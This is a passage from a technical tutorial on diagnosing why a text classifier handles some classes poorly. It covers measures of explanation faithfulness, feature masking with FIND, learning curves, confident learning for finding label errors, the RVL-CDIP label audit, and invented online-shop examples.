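So far the calculation has assumed that explanations are equally good for every class. Researchers test this with measures that need no planted cue. Two common ones start from the words that an explanation ranks highest. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, describe comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability when those words are removed, and sufficiency as a test of whether the words alone support the prediction:

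$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_k(x) - p_k(x \text{ without top words}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_k(x) - p_k(\text{top words only})$$

A faithful explanation should have a high value for the first and a low one for the second.

In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measured faithfulness separately for each class. Their method, AIM, trains a network to pick out words for every class at once. They gave the classifier only the ten words chosen to explain a class and counted how often it predicted that class. AIM's scores for four classes of news articles ranged from 54.6% to 84.7%. If the scores follow the order in which the paper lists the classes, the lowest is for business.

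| Data | Class | AIM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0 | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| News | 1 | 79.1% | 25.0% |
| News | 2 | 54.6% | 26.7% |
| News | 3 | 84.7% | 26.5% |
| Hate speech | 0 | 87.8% | 24.3% |
| Hate speech | 1 | 88.6% | 74.2% |

LIME's faithfulness scores for the two hate-speech classes, 24% and 74%, may reflect how often the classifier predicts each class. LIME's scores add up to about 100% in each collection, as they would if the classifier's answer hardly depended on which class LIME was explaining. On the news articles, LIME's word lists for two classes also shared about half their words, compared with 9% for AIM. When LIME explained only the class that the model had predicted, it scored 86.6%, so the low scores come from explanations of the other classes, which a developer needs to understand why the model didn't predict the true class.

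Dhaini and colleagues compared the quality of explanations for sentences about men and sentences about women, using six attribution methods and five language models. In one dataset, the sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she", and the task was to identify the gender, so the two groups were also the two classes. Across all their experiments, 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in explanation quality, and 54.8% showed one of at least modest size (0.2 standard deviations). Quality included how complicated the explanations were and how much they changed when the input changed slightly.

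The differences persisted when they trained models from scratch on the balanced pairs alone, so they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. A model could also learn to treat the two genders differently even when its training data is balanced. If it recognises "she" and labels everything else male, deleting "he" doesn't change its output, and comprehensiveness will be low for male sentences however good the explanation is. For a given model, the difference often went in the same direction across explanation methods, which fits this account.

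The same measures can make a weak class look badly explained. Suppose the online shop's classifier gives a delivery message a probability of 0.98 and a returns message one of 0.45. An ideal explanation finds all the evidence in each message, and deleting that evidence leaves a probability of one third for each of the three classes. Comprehensiveness, the resulting drop in probability, is 0.65 for delivery and only 0.12 for returns, though both explanations are perfect. A fairer measure would divide each drop by the largest drop that deleting the same number of words could produce.

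Explanations can differ in quality between classes because the texts differ. Bastings and colleagues found that most methods became less precise on longer inputs, so explanations of interviews may be worse than explanations of songs simply because interviews are longer. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied language models that turn SHAP values into prose. The prose was less faithful mostly for women and young employees, but the values of their other features caused the gap, not gender or age. A developer who compares a strong class with a weak one should therefore match the texts for length and confidence. Otherwise, the developer may mistake a faulty, scattered explanation for evidence of a fault in the weak class.

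### Unstable models and unstable explanations

When an explanation changes but should not, the cause could be the model or the explanation method. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two for LIME and two methods based on Shapley values. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, which pass through the model, or directly to the model's output probabilities. Increasing the noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings more, while noise in the outputs left them almost unchanged. Results were similar across four text collections. They conclude that the model is the more likely source of instability.

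The test may have been too easy for the explanation methods. At its highest level, the output noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for outputs between 0 and 1. Adding separate noise of that size to each variant of a text should have scrambled many word rankings. If the researchers added the same noise to every variant, it would shift only the constant in LIME's linear model and leave the word rankings unchanged.

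LIME can be unstable even when the model and texts stay the same. In the planted-cue experiment, its precision for single tokens in BERT's toxicity classifier was 0.67 with 100 variants per text and 0.98 with 1,000. When register keywords change between retrained models, the model has changed too. To separate the two sources of variation, a developer can explain the same text several times with one trained model, then retrain the model and repeat this with the same settings. Variation in the first step comes from the explanation method, and any additional variation in the second comes from training.

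### Explanations that look sensible

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. According to the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a common way to score plausibility is to compare the words an explanation highlights with the words people marked as evidence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because readers have no reason to doubt it.

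Some user tests measure plausibility, though they are not described that way. Vo and colleagues showed 30 students ten words that an explanation method had chosen from each film review and asked them to guess whether the review was positive. Excluding reviews they could not decide on, the students were right 90% of the time with AIM's words and 84% with LIME's. This shows that the words conveyed the reviewer's opinion. An explanation could be full of words like "great" and "enjoyed" even if the classifier relied on an actor's name, and the students would do just as well. The test also excluded every review the classifier got wrong.

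More plausible explanations are sometimes also more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations written by language models, and larger models tended to do better on both. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, concluded that clinical plausibility is no substitute for measuring faithfulness, though its ranking of explanation methods depended strongly on how the researchers measured faithfulness.

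A plausible explanation can make readers suspect a fault that the model doesn't have. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, three language models cited students' health when explaining predictions about them, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. Poor health is a believable reason for doing badly at school, so a reader who saw only the explanation would probably accept it.

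## Testing a suspected cause by changing one thing

An explanation gives a developer a possible cause to test. In the message about the shoes, "arrived" pushed the shop's classifier from returns towards delivery. But the word could have had the same attribution if the classifier had trained on too few returns messages, or if the shop had labelled similar messages inconsistently. If deleting "arrived" flips the prediction, that shows the model uses the word, but not why it learned to. To find out why, the developer has to change the data or the classes, retrain, and check whether the scores change in the way the suspected cause would produce and the other possible causes wouldn't.

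Four changes are practical for most text classifiers. An annotation artefact behaves like a spurious cue here.

| Cause of the weak class | Remove the cue and retrain | Equalise class sizes and retrain | Redefine the classes | Recheck the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Little change | The gap between classes closes; more examples keep helping | A clearer rule changes few labels | Reviewers confirm the labels |
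| Spurious cue | Errors fall on texts where the cue misleads | The gap remains | A clearer rule changes few labels | Reviewers confirm the labels |
| Label overlap | Little change | The gap remains; more examples soon stop helping | A clearer rule changes many labels, and the retrained model improves | Reviewers disagree with each other |
| Label errors | Little change, unless the cue goes with the wrong labels | The gap remains; more examples soon stop helping | The rule settles little that the old one did not | Reviewers agree with each other but not with the recorded labels |

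"Little change" means little compared with the variation between training runs, which was sometimes large for the hundred copies of BERT. A developer should therefore train several models before and after each change and compare the averages.

### Removing a cue with FIND

Removing a cue from only the test texts measures how much the current model relies on it. Removing it from the training texts too, and then retraining, shows whether a new model can classify well without it. Message headers can be removed in one step, but a cue in a neural network may be harder to remove because it may be part of a learned feature that responds to many different phrases.

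*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off a classifier's features. The classifiers tested were small convolutional networks with 30 features each. Each feature scans the text for patterns of two, three or four consecutive words and takes the value of the best match. The last layer gives every feature a weight for each class.

To show people what a feature responds to, FIND traces its value back to the words of each training text with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the relevance *R<sub>k</sub>* of a neuron *k* and divides it among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions *z<sub>jk</sub>*:

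$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the division stable. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of about 1.5 and 0.5. FIND collects the phrases that activated the feature into a word cloud, with larger type for stronger activation.

Ten Mechanical Turk workers then look at each cloud and choose the class it is relevant to, or answer that it could be either. If the majority's choice differs from the class that the feature's weights support, the researchers disable the feature. They do this with a masking matrix *Q*, which has the same shape as the weight matrix *W*:

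$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)\,f + b\bigr)$$

Here *f* holds the 30 feature values, *b* holds the constants, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Every entry of *Q* starts at one. Setting its *i*th column to zero removes feature *i* from the score of every class. FIND then freezes the part of the network that computes the features and retrains the last layer on the original data, so that the weights on the remaining features can adjust to the removal.

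A feasibility test checked whether people can judge features from the clouds. The researchers trained on 500 restaurant reviews and ranked the features by the workers' ratings. Without the ten best-rated features, macro F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.676, and without the ten worst it rose to 0.743. Nearly all of that rise came from one class. F1 for positive reviews went from 0.666 to 0.730, while F1 for negative reviews slipped from 0.758 to 0.754. (The means of these class scores are 0.712 and 0.742, so the paper probably computed macro F1 with the other formula that Opitz warns about.)

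The main experiments used the workers' majority votes. These are the results on test texts from the same source as the training data, averaged over three models:

| Data | Features disabled | Class | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.3 | Surgeon | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| | | Nurse | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Abusive language | 12 | Abusive | 0.682 | 0.671 |
| | | Not abusive | 0.876 | 0.865 |
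| Newsgroup posts | 14.3 | Atheism | 0.828 | 0.798 |
| | | Christianity | 0.875 | 0.853 |
| Clothing reviews | 6 | Negative | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| | | Positive | 0.862 | 0.855 |

Every class's score fell slightly on the test texts, which is expected if those texts contained the same spurious cues as the training data. But the newsgroup classifier's macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages about religion that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Atheism gained the most, about 15 points from an F1 of 0.567. The word clouds for that class had been full of names such as Keith and Schneider, even though the researchers had already stripped headers and footers.

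The clothing classifier had learned to treat "my … year old" as praise, because parents often write that a child loves something. After the researchers disabled six features, F1 for negative music reviews rose from 0.640 to 0.668, and F1 for positive ones stayed at 0.722.

For biographies, the aim was to reduce the difference in error rates between men and women. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues added up how far each group's false positive rate was from the overall rate. This sum fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same sum for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. Many of the remaining features mixed gender with occupation, as in "she supervises nursing students". When one annotator disabled every feature with prominent gender words, the sums fell to 0.118 and 0.085, with almost no further drop in F1.

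The method worked less well on abusive language. The workers' choices raised the sum for false positives from 0.232 to 0.303. The stricter rule disabled 18 features and lowered the sum to 0.205, but F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614, while the other class lost only two points. If a feature responds to "these girls are terrible", the mask can't remove the gender cue without also removing the insult.

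These experiments lack a control that disables the same number of features at random, so some of the gain on the web pages could come from having a simpler model rather than from removing the suspected cause. FIND is also hard to apply to larger networks such as BERT, which has 768 features before its last layer. For recurrent networks, the word clouds were a poor guide, since disabling the middle-rated features on restaurant reviews did more harm than disabling the best-rated ones.

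### Equalising class sizes

Developers often oversample, copying examples of the small classes until all classes are the same size. This gives a small class more weight in training but adds no new wording. For example, training data with a hundred copies of the same six messages still contains only six ways of asking to return something.

Subsampling is a better test. The developer randomly cuts every larger class to the size of the smallest, retrains, and repeats this with several random samples. If delivery then scores about as badly as returns, class size explains the gap. If delivery still scores much better, something else must contribute.

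A learning curve shows whether more examples would help. The developer trains on increasing numbers of examples from the weak class and plots its error rate, which often follows a curve of the form

$$e(n) \approx c + a\,n^{-b}$$

where *n* is the number of examples and *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose that recall for returns is 0.35 with 150 training messages, 0.46 with 300 and 0.55 with 600. The gains from each doubling are 0.11 and 0.09, which shrink so slowly that the fitted curve levels off near 0.95. If recall had instead been 0.48, 0.53 and 0.55, the curve would level off at about 0.56, and collecting more messages of the same kind would be a waste of money. With only 100 test messages the slope is more trustworthy than the predicted ceiling, because small errors in three points can move the ceiling a long way.

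*Comparison of Machine Learning Models to Classify Documents on Digital Development* (Ranaweera, Mawitagama and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which scores did not follow class size. The researchers classified 615 documents about digital development projects into twelve subject areas. They first oversampled each area to 100 training records and trained classifiers that each covered all twelve areas. They then trained separate yes-or-no classifiers for each area. The table shows the eight areas they report, with logistic regression as the classifier covering all twelve.

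| Area | Documents | F1, single classifier | Best F1, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy | 13 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Child Protection | 26 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Policy and Regulations | 31 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cybersecurity | 40 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Digital Information Services | 59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Data Systems | 84 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Digital Inclusion | 89 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Digital Finance | 149 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

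The rank correlation between an area's size and its F1 is 0.48 for the single classifier and −0.19 for the separate ones. Data Privacy, the smallest area, had an F1 of 0 in one set-up and 0.67 in the other. Data Systems scored no higher than 0.44 in either, despite having more than six times as many documents.

The scores for Data Privacy are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The separate classifiers' recall figures are consistent with a test set containing seven Data Privacy documents, which would leave six for training, and the last column reports the best of eight methods, chosen by their test scores. A shortage of examples may well be the main problem for Data Privacy. That explanation is less convincing for Data Systems, since Child Protection did far better with less than a third as many documents.

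Ranaweera and colleagues suggest that classifiers do well on classes whose documents resemble each other and differ from the rest. Their word clouds for Child Protection contain "child" and "adolescent", while those for Digital Inclusion contain "network", "people" and "phone", which could appear in almost any of the documents. They did not test this explanation by changing the classes. The original database had 851 entries, apparently because many documents belonged to several areas. The researchers kept one label for each document, so a classifier that predicted one of the discarded labels was marked wrong. A simple first test would be to give credit for any of a document's original labels, which would show how much of the poor performance on Data Systems comes from overlap between classes.

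### Merging or redefining the classes

The effect of merging two categories is easy to misread. If the shop merged delivery and returns, 43 errors would disappear from its confusion matrix and accuracy would rise from 0.78 to 0.93 without any retraining, whatever had caused the errors. As with the merged emotion labels, the fair comparison is between the retrained model and the old model's predictions scored under the merged classes.

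Redefining a boundary is a stricter test of overlap. The shop could write a rule for failed pick-ups and have two people label the same sample of messages under the old and new definitions, without seeing the classifier's predictions. If overlap is the cause, they should agree more often under the new rule. The shop then relabels both the training and test messages and retrains. It also has to score the old model against the new test labels, or it would credit the new model with improvements that come from the relabeling. A language model that classifies from a codebook needs no retraining, which is why the revisions for political events could be tested one entry at a time.

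### Finding suspect labels

Rechecking every label is slow, so developers often use a classifier to find labels that may be wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used way to do this. It starts with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. Each text's class probabilities therefore come from a model that was not trained on that text's label.

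Next, each class *j* gets a threshold, the average probability of *j* among the set *X<sub>j</sub>* of texts labelled *j*:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x)$$

A text labelled *i* counts as a likely member of *j* if *p<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is at least *t<sub>j</sub>*. If several classes reach their thresholds, the text counts as a likely member of the one with the highest probability. If none does, the text is not counted. Suppose the shop's thresholds are 0.85 for billing, 0.80 for delivery and 0.55 for returns.

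| Message | Recorded label | Billing | Delivery | Returns | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want a refund for these boots" | returns | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | returns |
| "Where is my parcel?" | returns | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 | delivery (suspect) |
| "Parcel arrived today, shoes too small, please collect them" | returns | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.37 | none |
| "The courier never picked up my return" | delivery | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | returns (suspect) |

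The message about the shoes shows why the method uses thresholds. The classifier rates delivery as the most likely category, so a plain list of its errors would include this message. But the probability it gives delivery, 0.60, is below that category's threshold, so the method leaves the correct label alone.

The method estimates how many labels are wrong by scaling its counts up to the size of each class. If it counts 45 of the 100 messages labelled returns as returns, 15 as delivery and the other 40 as no class, it scales the 45 and 15 up to 75 and 25, and so estimates that 25 of the 100 labels are wrong. The developer can then review the suspect messages, or remove them and retrain.

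The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class, not its wording. This assumption fails when classes overlap, and the last message in the table is a suspected label error even though both labels fit it.

Disagreements that run about equally in both directions suggest overlapping classes, while those that run mostly one way suggest a labelling habit. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method counted 437 pictures labelled "green lizard" as chameleons and 435 labelled "chameleon" as green lizards, which suggests overlap. When people checked 500 of the ImageNet images it flagged, 58% had some problem, such as fitting several classes.

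Northcutt and colleagues also tried the method on Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars. Removing the reviews suspected of having wrong labels raised the accuracy of a logistic regression from 86.3% to 89.8%. The gain would be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because they deliberately included so many suspect reviews in the training set, about 244,000 out of a million. Some suspect reviews had correct labels, such as the sarcastic one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", which the classifier classified as positive.

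Newer methods for text are also far from perfect. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measures how often a wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a correct one. The best score that needs only the final model averaged 0.723 on this measure over nine text-classification settings, where guessing would give 0.5.

Reviewers should see the messages with suspect labels mixed with other messages, and without the classifier's predictions. If they recheck only the labels that differ from those predictions, every label they change to match a prediction raises the classifier's score, even when the original label was correct.

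### An audit of 400,000 labels

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages that became public through litigation against American tobacco companies. It has 16 classes of 25,000 pages each, so class size can't explain differences in performance between them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of every label, which took seven annotators about two years. The original release had no class definitions, so the reviewers first had to write them.

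| Class | Fits no class | Another class is correct | Fits several classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Memo | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All 16 classes | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

Larson and Leach say that errors in the letter class are concentrated at its boundary with memos. Of the 3,878 letters that received another label, 84% were labelled as memos. But these letter-memo errors make up only about two-fifths of all errors in the class, because roughly half of the mislabelled letters fit none of the 16 classes.

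Confident learning, an automatic filter for label errors, would have missed most of the wrong labels, since it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of those on the test pages. The errors followed a consistent pattern, which models learned, so they were confident in the wrong answers. If an automatic filter flags few labels in a class the classifier handles poorly, that is therefore only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

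LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's image, words and layout, scored 94.8% with the original labels and 94.6% when only the test labels were corrected. It scored 97.5% when the training labels were corrected too. The model trained on the original labels had predicted the old, wrong label for three-quarters of the relabelled test pages. A developer who corrected only the test set would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the label errors were harmless.

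The gain was much larger on 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, where accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from one class, handwritten pages. Models recognised 16% to 31% of these pages when trained on the original labels and 93% when trained on the corrected ones.

A developer who only needs to know how common label errors are can check a random sample. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this on 30,908 images, of which 8.09% had wrong labels. A median of 1,394 checks was enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Because this rate is for the whole collection, the developer would need a separate sample to estimate the rate in a weak class.

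### Two shops with the same confusion matrix

Suppose the classifiers at two online shops both have the confusion matrix from the start, with 35 of 100 returns messages labelled as delivery. Both were trained on 3,000 delivery messages and 600 returns messages, and "arrived" has the highest contrastive attribution in both sets of errors.

In shop A, most of the delivery messages in the training data came from a web form that inserted the sentence "My parcel has not arrived". Shop B has no such form, but nobody decided which category failed pick-ups belong in. The figures below are invented recall scores for returns and delivery.

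| Change, followed by retraining | Shop A, returns | Shop A, delivery | Shop B, returns | Shop B, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Replace "arrived" with a placeholder everywhere | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Cut every class to 600 training messages | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Count every failed pick-up as a return | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Correct clear label errors under the old definitions | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

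Removing "arrived" fixes the problem in shop A but does not improve results for returns in shop B, where the word was common in confusing messages but did not cause the errors. The new labelling rule helps with returns in shop B but not with the problem in shop A. It also changes the labels of six test messages in shop B from delivery to returns. Scored against the new labels, the old model has a recall of 0.58 for returns and 0.94 for delivery, so all of the gain for delivery comes from relabelling, and nearly all of the gain for returns comes from retraining.

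Making the class sizes equal leaves most of the gap in both shops. This is evidence against a shortage of examples as the cause, but it doesn't distinguish shop A from shop B. The easiest first step would have been to have two employees label the 100 returns messages independently, before training a new model. They might agree on 96 messages in shop A and 68 in shop B.

### When two causes act together

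Real classifiers can have both faults. A third imaginary shop, C, has the web form and no rule for pick-ups. Removing "arrived" raises the number of correct returns messages from 55 to 63, adding the rule alone raises it to 66, and making both changes raises it to 86. The joint gain of 31 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 19, because 12 messages fail for both reasons and need both changes. Someone who tried each change separately and dropped it after a disappointing result would miss this larger gain. When two causes are plausible, it is worth training sets of models with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

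RVL-CDIP contains a real interaction of this kind. Lawyers' staff or others who produced the documents for the litigation stamped identification codes on 92% of the pages. The codes are not based on a page's type, but pages with neighbouring numbers tend to share a label, and a classifier using only the codes was 69% accurate.

Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the accuracy of BERT, which uses only a page's text, by 1.4 points with the original labels and by 0.3 with the corrected ones. The models relied on the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the page didn't support. On test pages that fitted no class, fitted several or remained doubtful, BERT and the other three networks that use text lost about 8 points without the codes, compared with roughly one point on the rest. The corrected test set leaves those pages out, so part of the difference between the drops with the original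 and corrected labels comes from scoring easier pages.

Larson and Leach also checked whether erasing the codes had damaged the pages. Four image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did 0.3 to 1.8 points better without the codes. The trained models' losses therefore came from what they had learned about the codes. A developer who deletes a suspected word can run the same check by having a general language model classify the texts before and after the deletion.

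### Gains that another class pays for

A change can raise the weak class's score without making the classifier better at telling the classes apart. Suppose the shop gives returns messages more weight in training. The new model correctly labels 20 of the 35 returns messages that the old one missed, but it also mislabels 18 more delivery messages as returns. F1 rises from 0.66 to 0.74 for returns and falls from 0.77 to 0.74 for delivery. Macro F1 rises by one point, although the classifier labels only two more of the 300 messages correctly.

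The shop may still want this trade if missing a return is worse than misplacing a delivery question. But the trade is weak evidence about the cause, because almost any class gains recall when a model predicts it more often. To check whether the model has learned something new, the developer can pair every returns message with every delivery message and calculate the share of pairs in which the returns message has the larger margin in favour of returns. A real repair raises that share. If the share stays the same, the change has only moved the cut-off, which the developer could have done without retraining by adding a constant to the returns score.
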